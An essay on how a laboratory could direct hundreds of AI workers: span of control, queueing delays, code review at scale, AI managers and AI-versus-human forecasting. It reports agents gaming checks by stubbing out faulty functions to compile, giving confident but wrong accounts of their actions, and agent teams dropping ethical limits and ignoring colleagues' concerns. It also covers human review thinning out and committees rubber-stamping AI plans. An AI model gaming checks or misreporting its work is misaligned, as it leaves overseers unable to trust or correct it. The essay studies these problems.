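Luis Garicano's model, published in 2000, saves attention by having the lowest layer deal with common problems and pass up only what it can't solve. Suppose a laboratory has 100 questions, and each takes 15 minutes at every layer it reaches. If the director answers them all, that takes 25 hours. If a first layer solves 80 of them and a second layer solves 16 of the remaining 20, the director sees only four and spends one hour on them. The three layers together spend 31 hours, so the laboratory uses 24% more time in total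 to free 24 of the director's 25 hours.

People or AI systems in the first layer must recognise when a question is too hard for them. If 5 of their 80 answers are wrong and nobody notices, the director misses more hard cases than the four that reach her. She could have someone check a random sample of the solved cases, which would take far less work than reading them all.

In Garicano's model, workers learn less and send more questions to their superiors when asking becomes easier, but they settle more questions themselves when acquiring knowledge becomes easier. AI tools make both easier, so they could either add to a director's workload or reduce it.

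### Which costs AI tools can lower

AI tools make communication less work by summarizing, searching, translating and drafting. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, either alone or in pairs. People working alone with an AI tool did about as well as pairs without one. Without the tool, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it their proposals were more balanced. The tool seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that people would otherwise get from a colleague in another department.

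Meetings appear harder to change. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave an AI tool to a random half of more than 6,000 office workers. Those who got it spent less time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but did not spend significantly less time in meetings. People can answer email faster without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone to change their habits. Both experiments used tools from 2023 and 2024, so newer tools may do more.

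Faster drafting can move the delay to another step. In an example from Wang, a software team can draft 4 changes a day, review 5 and integrate 9, so it completes 4. If AI doubles the drafting speed, the team completes only 5, because review is now the slowest step. If the team also raises its review capacity to 8, it completes 8. The calculation leaves out rework, which would add to the reviewers' load if faster drafting produced worse drafts.

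A shared summary can make a committee's judgment worse. Suppose AI tools cut the effort each link takes to a tenth, but all the members read the same AI-written summary and the correlation of their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The lowest possible loss is then 57.3, compared with 49 for the committee without tools. In this model, the tools increase the loss once the correlation exceeds about 0.41. The laboratory could keep the correlation lower by giving each member a different part of the original reports to read.

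AI systems also lose effort and information when they coordinate. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, a preprint, attributes much of this loss to passing information from one agent to another. A summary may drop evidence, the meaning may drift, and the recipient has to check the result. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising agents, and also ran real language models on work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that copied human teams often did worse than those in which the agents shared a lasting record. The simulation depends on the losses Liu built into it, so it is better evidence of how such losses could arise than of how large they are. The study still gives the laboratory a reason to let its workers read one another's full results instead of having a chain of AI managers pass summaries along.

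Conflicts of interest remain even when information is easy to get. The two chemists who each want 20 more workers could read the same perfect forecast and still argue, because only one can have the workers. AI tools might prolong the dispute by giving each side new arguments. The laboratory would help more by setting a deadline or letting someone with no stake in either project decide.

Somebody also has to be accountable for the result. Liu gives the examples of lawyers, for advice that AI agents helped to prepare, and engineers, for the software they release. An AI summary can help the person who approves an animal study, but that person is still responsible if the study should never have happened. Accountable people therefore have good reason to check the evidence, which uses some of the time that the AI saved.

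Understanding takes time too. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, emphasises that people can usually extract only part of what matters from the information they have, and that they also spend effort deciding what to look for. A good summary reduces both burdens, but somebody still has to read it and think about it. If each of the laboratory's 300 workers sent the director one page a day and she read each page in two minutes, reading alone would take her ten hours a day.

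## Whether institutions can decide fast enough for many AI workers

A director who needs ten hours a day just to read her workers' reports will often keep them waiting for answers, and a committee will usually keep them waiting longer. In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, groups needed no more data than individuals did, but they took more time. These delays matter to a laboratory with 300 AI workers because a worker produces nothing while it waits for a decision.

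### Latency and throughput

*Latency* is how long a worker waits for a decision. *Throughput* is how many decisions a planner makes in a given time. Robert Miles explains the difference with two ways of sending a large file. A dial-up connection delivers the first part almost immediately but the rest slowly. A disk in the post takes days to arrive but can deliver far more data per day. Miles thinks companies are like the disk, with high latency but also high throughput.

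Miles argues that adding people raises throughput when the work can be divided. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers almost ten times as fast as one person, because each of them takes a hundred. They can't speed up a simulation in the same way, because each simulated second depends on the one before it. A group also can't react faster than its slowest necessary part, which in a company is a person thinking, so a company's latency is at best that of one person and usually worse. Miles adds that this slowness makes companies easier to control, because even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them.

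A group whose members take turns can respond faster than one particular person. If the director goes home at six, a question that arrives at seven waits until morning, while three directors working in shifts could answer it within minutes. But shifts can only reduce the delay to the time that one person who is awake and free takes to answer.

### How many workers one planner can direct

A planner's *span of control* is the number of workers it can direct without leaving them idle or unchecked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the term from research on human organisations and asks how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who wrote the paper, expect the answer to depend on the task, how serious mistakes would be and how reliable the agents are.

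Robotics researchers have a simple rule for the upper limit. In 2003, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed measuring an operator's *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can run at once. In its simplest form, the rule is

fan-out = time between a worker's decisions ÷ time each decision takes

Some versions count only the time a robot runs alone and then add one, for the robot that the operator is attending to.

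Suppose each of the laboratory's 300 AI workers needs a decision every four hours. Then 75 decisions fall due every hour.

| Planner | Time per decision | Decisions per hour | Workers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 5 minutes | 12 | 48 |
| Committee | 30 minutes | 2 | 8 |

The laboratory would need seven directors, each with their own workers, or 38 committees. If it has only one committee, each decision must cover about 38 cases.

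Even these figures assume that the planner works around the clock. AI workers can run all night, so each needs six decisions a day. A director who works eight hours without a break can make 96 decisions, enough for 16 workers. A committee that meets for eight hours every day can keep up with fewer than three workers, and its members would have no time left for chemistry.

### Why queues form early

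A director with a fan-out of 48 can't direct 48 workers without delay, because their questions don't arrive at even intervals. Three workers may finish at the same moment, and the director can't use the quiet half-hour she had earlier to answer them.

Queueing theory makes it possible to estimate the delay. Suppose workers run for four hours on average and decisions take five minutes on average, but both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution, the usual assumption in simple models). Define

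G(n) = 1 + (n/48) × G(n − 1), with G(0) = 1

A director with n workers is then free for a fraction 1/G(n) of the time, and the average wait can be calculated from how many decisions she makes.

| Workers | Director busy | Average wait before she starts | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 48% | 4 minutes | 4% |
| 36 | 71% | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 48 | 89% | 24 minutes | 11% |
| 60 | 99% | 59 minutes | 21% |
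| 300 | 100% | 21 hours | 84% |

The wait grows slowly at first, then more than doubles between 36 and 48 workers and again between 48 and 60. A director who wants time to think about difficult cases should therefore take on well under 48 workers. If she took on all 300, only about 48 would be busy at any moment, and the laboratory would be paying for the other 252 without getting more work done.

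Slow decisions make this worse. A committee with eight workers, its full fan-out, would keep each worker waiting 44 minutes on average and then take another 30 minutes to decide, so the workers would lose 24% of their time.

### If workers run longer alone

Fan-out, the number of workers one decision-maker can serve, rises in proportion to the time a worker can run without help. A single director who takes five minutes per decision could serve all 300 workers only if each ran for 25 hours between decisions. With the committee, each worker would have to run for 150 hours, or more than six days.

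Time horizons are measured in human hours, so 25 hours may be further away than their rapid growth suggests. An agent that works four times as fast as a chemist finishes a 16-hour task in four hours, then returns with a question. OpenAI's own success rates also suggest that long assignments often come back unfinished or wrong.

Longer tasks also take longer to judge. If workers run for eight hours instead of four, but the director needs ten minutes instead of five to understand each result, her fan-out is still 48. Her fan-out rises only if she can judge a day's work almost as quickly as an hour's. That is realistic when a program can test the result, but much less so when she has to assess an argument for dropping a line of research.

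Keeping tasks short for safety makes it harder for institutions to decide fast enough, because halving the length of tasks doubles the number of decisions. A laboratory that limits its AI workers to one-hour tasks for safety must make 300 decisions an hour.

### What happens when reviewers fall behind

Software companies already face this problem, because AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

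The company approached its target in the tenth month. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
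| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

At this company, most work went through even when reviewers were busy, because people looked at less of it or approved it without comment. In the simple queueing model, it would have piled up. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the data can't show exactly how much attention fell. But the steady number of commented reviews suggests that people's capacity for detailed review hardly changed.

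The lighter review did no obvious damage. The share of changes that the company later had to undo fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with repairs than with new features. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues are cautious about this, since such measures miss defects that take months to appear and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with unlimited AI tools and many new projects, and the tools were not randomly assigned to developers.

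Anthropic, too, reports that human code review has become its bottleneck, according to the technology site The Decoder, which connects this with Amdahl's law. The law says that if people's decisions take up a share h of a project's time and AI makes everything else k times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times as fast. With h at 20% and k at 10, the project speeds up about 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast workers could only make it five times as fast.

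Developers disagree about human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees it as the obstacle to faster work and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM is in the first camp and tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Interviews show more clearly how individual developers spend their attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran. They set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately, and then reviewed the results.

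That review took a lot of work. When an agent corrected one fault, it might also change something elsewhere, so developers felt they had to read everything again, and one result could need several decisions. Some developers read every line of code that other people would depend on, but let agents run freely on prototypes. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The interviews describe agents that are now more than a year old, and interviews with 17 people, mostly from one company, can't show how common each habit is.

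Nearly all this evidence comes from software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software accounted for almost half of agents' actions in a large sample of Anthropic's customers. Code reviewers can rely on automatic tests, but a toxicologist who falls behind has fewer ways to tell which reports are safe to skip.

### One engineer and 64 agents

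A person can direct many agents at once if most of the decisions are already in writing. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents running at once. This is his own account, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

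He worked in stages:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tested the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. He ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, first to translate the files, then to fix errors and get the tests to pass. In each, one agent made a change, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
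4. He read samples of the output. When he found a problem, he changed the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

The agents recorded 6,502 separate changes. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken 542 hours, more than twice the 264 hours in 11 days. Sumner could direct so many agents only because he made decisions about the process and let that process handle the individual changes.

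Problems appeared quickly when an instruction was missing. About two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, they were disrupting one another's unsaved work, because they shared copies of the code and ran commands that set aside or erased changes. Later, Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run, and the agents achieved this by replacing faulty functions with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

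The project was unusually easy to direct in one respect, because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked in any programming language, and the new version only had to behave like the old one. Sumner writes that there were only two big questions: whether to translate everything at once and how closely to follow the original. An antibiotic laboratory has no test suite for choosing between soil bacteria and small proteins. But its planners also face only a few big questions, and most of the 75 decisions due every hour are smaller.

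### Deciding before the question comes up

The committee could settle many routine cases in advance by writing rules. It might rule that workers should drop any molecule that kills more than a tenth of liver cells at the intended dose, or that a research line loses half its workers after eight months without a hit. When a rule covers a case, workers wait almost no time for a decision. A rule that takes three hours to write takes as long as six ordinary decisions, so it saves time once it settles a seventh case. Committees are also better suited to writing rules than to answering questions all day, because they can take their time over rules.

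A budget is a rule that works even when nobody can foresee the cases it will cover. If each of 300 workers may spend $50 on computing before it has to ask for approval, together they can waste at most $15,000 between checks.

A committee that sets a rule instead of judging each case loses the chance to notice when a case is different. A molecule that fails the liver test might be easy to alter, and a chemist who saw the result would try to fix it. Mistakes in a rule also spread fast. If one bad rule governed all the workers' decisions, they would apply it to 1,800 cases in a day before anyone reviewed it.

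Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. The European Union's AI Act is an extreme example. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations for high-risk systems are now delayed until December 2027 and August 2028. They argue that the Act assumes systems with stable risks and clear limits, an assumption that fits agents badly. A laboratory can rewrite its own rules in an afternoon, but only if someone is watching for signs that the rules need to change.

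### Mission command

Armies have long had to act before orders could arrive. In the nineteenth century, Prussian officers developed what is now called *mission command*. A commander tells subordinates the aim, the reason for it and the limits, and lets them choose the method. If an officer who is supposed to cross a river finds the bridge destroyed, he can look for another crossing without asking, because he knows why his unit has to reach the other side.

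For the laboratory, this would mean telling a worker to find out whether a family of molecules is worth a month of laboratory time, instead of listing six analyses to run in sequence. The worker would not be allowed to order animal tests, but it could skip any analysis that earlier results had made pointless.

A small experiment offers some support. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Rui Liu (2026) had one AI model plan software repairs and a cheaper one carry them out. The pair solved 26 of 50 tasks when the worker had to follow the plan exactly, 27 when it could use its own judgment throughout, and 32 when it was free on its first attempt but then had to follow the planner's corrections. These differences could partly be chance, since identical set-ups sometimes gave different results. In an earlier trial, one repair succeeded only because the worker added a setting that the plan had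 left out.

Decisions are less uniform under mission command. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had learned not to leave agents alone for long, because they made conflicting technical choices in different parts of a project, hours apart. Officers avoid some of these conflicts through years of shared training.

Human workers can object to an order that makes no sense. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents may be reluctant to do so and may carry out any request that doesn't break a fixed safety rule. Letting AI workers choose their methods is of little use if they never report that the aim is mistaken.

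A worker that understands a broad aim and adapts its methods to serve it is also less safe, because it is closer to the kind of system that short tasks are meant to avoid. The laboratory can limit this risk by stating the purpose of each task without describing the whole plan, but then workers will sometimes misjudge what would help.

### Batches and exceptions

The committee could also collect questions for half an hour and answer them together. Each batch would contain about 38 cases. Workers would wait 45 minutes on average, 15 for the batch to close and 30 for the decision, much less than they would wait for separate decisions. Batches suit similar cases, such as 38 molecules that have failed the same test.

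Batches suit mixed cases badly, because a committee that has to judge 38 cases separately in half an hour has only 47 seconds for each. Batches also concentrate errors. If a committee is right 90% of the time and decides each case separately, with independent mistakes, it gets about four of the 38 wrong. If it makes one judgment for the whole batch, it usually gets every case right, but one batch in ten is entirely wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but 38 workers making the same mistake could end a promising line of research. If only four made it, there would be enough other workers to show that something was wrong.

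Institutions can also save time by letting workers decide ordinary cases and send only exceptions upward. The layers of managers in Garicano's model save attention this way. At 75 decisions an hour, the director could handle at most 16% and the committee fewer than 3%, and both would have to receive smaller shares to avoid queues.

If the committee makes two of every hour's 75 decisions and AI workers get 1% of the rest wrong, the workers will make about 18 mistakes a day that nobody above them sees. The workers may not notice these mistakes either. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that agents gave confident but wrong explanations of their actions about a tenth of the time.

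Tomašev and colleagues suggest using fixed checkpoints in stable conditions and having humans intervene as problems arise in uncertain ones. They also recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions. The laboratory could sensibly require approval for every animal study, however confident the worker is, and rely on exceptions and random checks for computer analyses. Animal studies are rare enough that the committee can take its time over them.

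### When an AI manager becomes the planner

The laboratory could put an AI manager in charge of every ten workers. If each of the 30 managers answered its own workers' questions and sent one decision to the top every four hours, the top would receive 7.5 decisions an hour, which a director could handle but a committee could not.

The main results of Liu's experiment suggest that such managers can help. The manager was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the worker was the cheaper GPT-5-mini. The manager could not open the code itself. It asked workers to investigate, wrote a plan from their reports and then reviewed the repair. These are the results on 200 tasks:

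| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Strong manager directs weak worker | 62% |
| Strong model works alone | 60% |
| Strong manager only reviews the weak worker's results | 53% |
| Weak model works alone | 51% |

Almost all the improvement came from directing the work, and reviewing finished results added only two percentage points. If the same holds for people, a committee that only approves or rejects results contributes much less than one that helps decide what workers should look for.

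The manager also had to be capable. With the weak model in both roles, the pair solved 21 of 50 tasks, compared with 22 for the weak model alone. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but adding the manager took about five times as much text processing for no visible benefit. Liu did not test a weak manager with a strong worker, which may become the arrangement between people and AI workers. But he cites research in which weak coordinating models with strong subordinates beat groups of equally capable models by 31% on some tests.

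A trial outside software gave mixed results. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money in the first month. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company introduced better models, better tools and a second AI agent as "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Because several things changed at once, the trial doesn't show how much the "CEO" agent contributed.

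Liu's manager did nearly everything a planner does, on a small scale. It split the task, put the parts in order and decided when the work was good enough. But a person had chosen the fault to repair, a program could test the result, and fixed limits stopped the manager after a few rounds. In one early run without a limit, it ordered 317 investigations of a single fault. To the laboratory, a manager like this is still an AI worker, because it has one bounded task whose result people can judge separately.

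An AI manager becomes the planner when people can no longer judge its result, or when it can change the aim. A manager that must use ten workers to screen 2,000 molecules for liver damage by Friday has a bounded task, but if it can also move those workers from soil bacteria to small proteins because proteins look more promising, it is making the long-range plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists long-range planning among the things agents currently do worst, because nothing shows whether a plan was the best one and early errors compound.

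The change can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose the AI managers send the committee 38 recommendations every half-hour, and the committee approves them all. The committee still has formal authority, but the managers are choosing the plan. The laboratory could test for this by planting a few bad recommendations and counting how many the committee rejects. If it rejects none, people would have more influence if the committee reviewed fewer recommendations and spent longer on each.

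The committee could then decide only the aim, how to divide workers among research lines, and whether to end a line. It might face only a few such decisions a month, so throughput would no longer be a problem, but latency still would be. If the committee takes a week to move 100 workers off a hopeless line, the laboratory loses 100 worker-weeks, or 400 weeks of a chemist's work if the workers are four times as fast as chemists. If an AI manager could pause a line immediately, the laboratory would at least save the cost of running the workers while the committee decides what they do next. A mistaken pause would do little harm, since the committee could restart the line at its next meeting.

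## What human members add once AI systems forecast and plan too

Leaving only the few big decisions to a human committee still makes the plan worse if an AI system would judge them better than the best pool of people. The case for human planners would then have to rest on safety, on who has the right to decide, or on questions of value that no forecast can settle. If people judge about as well as AI systems but make different mistakes, keeping people involved could improve the plan.

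### A prediction that people would keep up

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They argue that chance decides much of the outcome, and that trained people already forecast almost as well as this allows. They think few real tasks resemble chess, where human weaknesses let a program perform far better than people. They don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful, or how to treat minor human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that are regularly too high or too low.

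A tie between AI systems and a good human team would therefore fit the prediction. A clear and growing AI lead would refute it.

### The forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices and interest rates, and from prediction platforms. Its Brier scores use half the scale of the Good Judgment Project's, so a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

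In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the best system 0.017 behind and projected a tie for November 2026. The institute reported a likely tie in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

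Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human answers all date from a single round in 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although their usual method depends on discussion and updating. The institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the age of the human answers becomes less reliable over time. The comparison also favours people in one way, because the human score is the median of a crowd while each AI score belongs to a single system, as a reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out. AI systems have therefore caught up with a pool of people who did not work as a team.

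Some of the AI systems may also be relying on human judgment. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on platform questions, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that no entrant reliably beat the price it was shown, and that 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Copying prices would not help the antibiotic laboratory, because there is no market on its soil bacteria.

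Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids an outdated human baseline by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best bots scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
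|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus in its reply to the institute, but the two latest seasons don't support that point. Professionals still took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Adding more AI systems didn't help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

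An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winner. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, so the contest against professionals is stronger evidence.

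So far, the record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI systems have caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. But the gap on Metaculus shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. If chance sets the limit near human level, the scores should level off over the next few seasons. The questions also only partly match the prediction, since the cup covered oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics.

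Even when AI systems and human forecasters are equally accurate, the AI systems are much cheaper and faster. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A laboratory that needs forecasts on 50 molecules would buy them from an AI system even if people were slightly more accurate.

### Distant questions and "what if" questions

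All these results come from short-term questions. Cassi's entry dates from May 2026, so the July comparison can cover only about two months of outcomes, and the Metaculus Cup runs for four months. Nobody has rigorously tested AI systems on questions several years away, because good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, believes that human judgment still has an edge on such questions. People have at least some record of forecasting further ahead. In a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

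A planner also has to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a laboratory is to produce a drug if it chooses small proteins. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and think AI systems still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions.

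AI systems may eventually be better than decision markets at separating what a choice causes from the circumstances that lead people to make it. A market's price can mix the two. An AI system could forecast the result of each choice under every combination of ten yes-or-no circumstances, then compare the choices within each combination. There are 1,024 combinations, more than any pool of human forecasters would work through. The institute's researchers are testing AI systems on a clone of the strategy game Civilization because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what it caused.

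Neither people nor AI systems have a good record of forecasting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A laboratory that bases a five-year plan on what its AI workers will be able to do shouldn't rely heavily on forecasts from either.

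### Whether mixed groups beat their better half

People might still improve the plan if they and AI systems do better together than either would alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that they usually don't. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

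Combining people with an AI system beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better at the task, but adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI system was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI system.

The result also depended on the task. People and AI systems deciding together between given options performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they performed 0.19 better, though only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks and the gain could be chance. Planning involves both kinds of work, so it might work well for people and AI systems to draft lines of research together, then let whichever has the better record choose among those lines. But the experiments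 appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people work with current systems.

The Procter & Gamble experiment, published in 2025, tested creative work. Compared with individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. When AI was available, adding a colleague barely raised the average score. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth, which matters more to a laboratory that needs one excellent plan. No group consisted of AI alone, so the experiment can't show whether the work needed people at all.

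Medical diagnosis provides better evidence for mixed groups. In 2025, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used a computer to combine doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases with those of five language models. The doctors and models never discussed the cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models because doctors and models tended to fail on different cases, so a doctor often had the right answer when the models missed it.

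Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen. If the Metaculus professionals do so too, then people with AI help have only tied with AI systems working alone, which would suggest that people add little on short questions.

### When a human vote helps

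Whether people improve a pool depends on how accurate they are and how closely their errors resemble the AI system's. Let a be the AI system's typical error, h the people's typical error and ρ the correlation between the two. If neither side errs consistently in one direction, the best weight for the people is

(a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah)

The committee's estimates deserve positive weight only if ρ, the correlation between its errors and the AI system's, is smaller than a/h, the AI system's typical error divided by the committee's. If the AI system's estimates of how long a research line will take are typically off by 4 months and the committee's by 5, the committee's estimates deserve some weight as long as ρ is below 0.8.

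| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the committee | Typical error at that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 3.1 months | 3.2 months |
| 0.5 | 29% | 3.8 months | 3.9 months |
| 0.8 | 0% | 4.0 months | 4.3 months |

At a correlation of 0.8, giving the committee's estimate any weight makes the combined estimate worse. If the AI system improves until it is typically off by only 2 months, the correlation has to be below 0.4 for the committee to improve the estimate. The committee can lower the correlation by learning things the AI system doesn't know, for instance by visiting a factory or talking to hospital doctors. Its members should also write down their estimates before they see the AI system's.

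The same holds for votes. Suppose an AI system is right about a molecule 90% of the time and two chemists are each right 80% of the time. If all their mistakes are independent, a majority of the three is right 93% of the time. If the two chemists always agree, they outvote the AI system whenever it disagrees, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. A single chemist who overruled the AI system every time they disagreed would also lower accuracy, because the AI system is right in 69% of those cases. She should overrule it only when she has evidence it lacks.

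### Organisations made only of AI agents

If people add little accuracy, the laboratory could staff the whole institution with AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to ethical limits in such an organisation. It compares single agents with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks.

In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, the consultancy had to propose how a regional bank could grow and raise its profit margins, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. In each of the remaining two tasks, a software team built a program. One recommended news on a site where false stories attracted more views. The other decided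 which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

AI graders scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed principles from the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured views and costs, as well as the share of false stories and missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Proposals from single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got perfect ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

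Transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work, and agents with a narrow task such as financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Second, other agents emailed their concerns, but colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much false news as possible, even though it had itself written a more balanced method.

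A planner may rely on short tasks for safety, because a worker that sees only its own subgoal has little chance to form long-term goals. But that worker also has little chance to notice that the plan is harmful, so someone has to keep track of the whole plan and write its limits into every task.

The gap varies widely between models. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy (from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) and in the sepsis task, but it did not shrink in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one scored low on ethics in both arrangements. Newer models may do better still, but a laboratory would have to test the whole organisation to find out, because it can't infer this from tests of single agents.

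Other designs may also be safer. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of more than 50 agents in which critics can veto any result. The researchers report that it caught over 90% of errors before a user saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. However, they work for the company that built the system, and catching faulty data analysis differs from catching harmful plans. Shen and colleagues found that adding reviews alone did not close the ethics gap.

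A committee of agents, even a well-designed one, would also differ from a human committee in legitimacy. Liu argues that the agents' deliberation doesn't create it, but produces text that may or may not reflect independent evidence.

### Being able to follow those who decide

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled can roughly follow one another's thinking. Legislators overseeing a central bank, for example, can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Each check can work when another fails, so legislators can still replace the leaders of a secretive bank. But all three checks require legislators who can judge the bank's performance, so they would weaken together if an AI system far more capable than its overseers did the bank's job.

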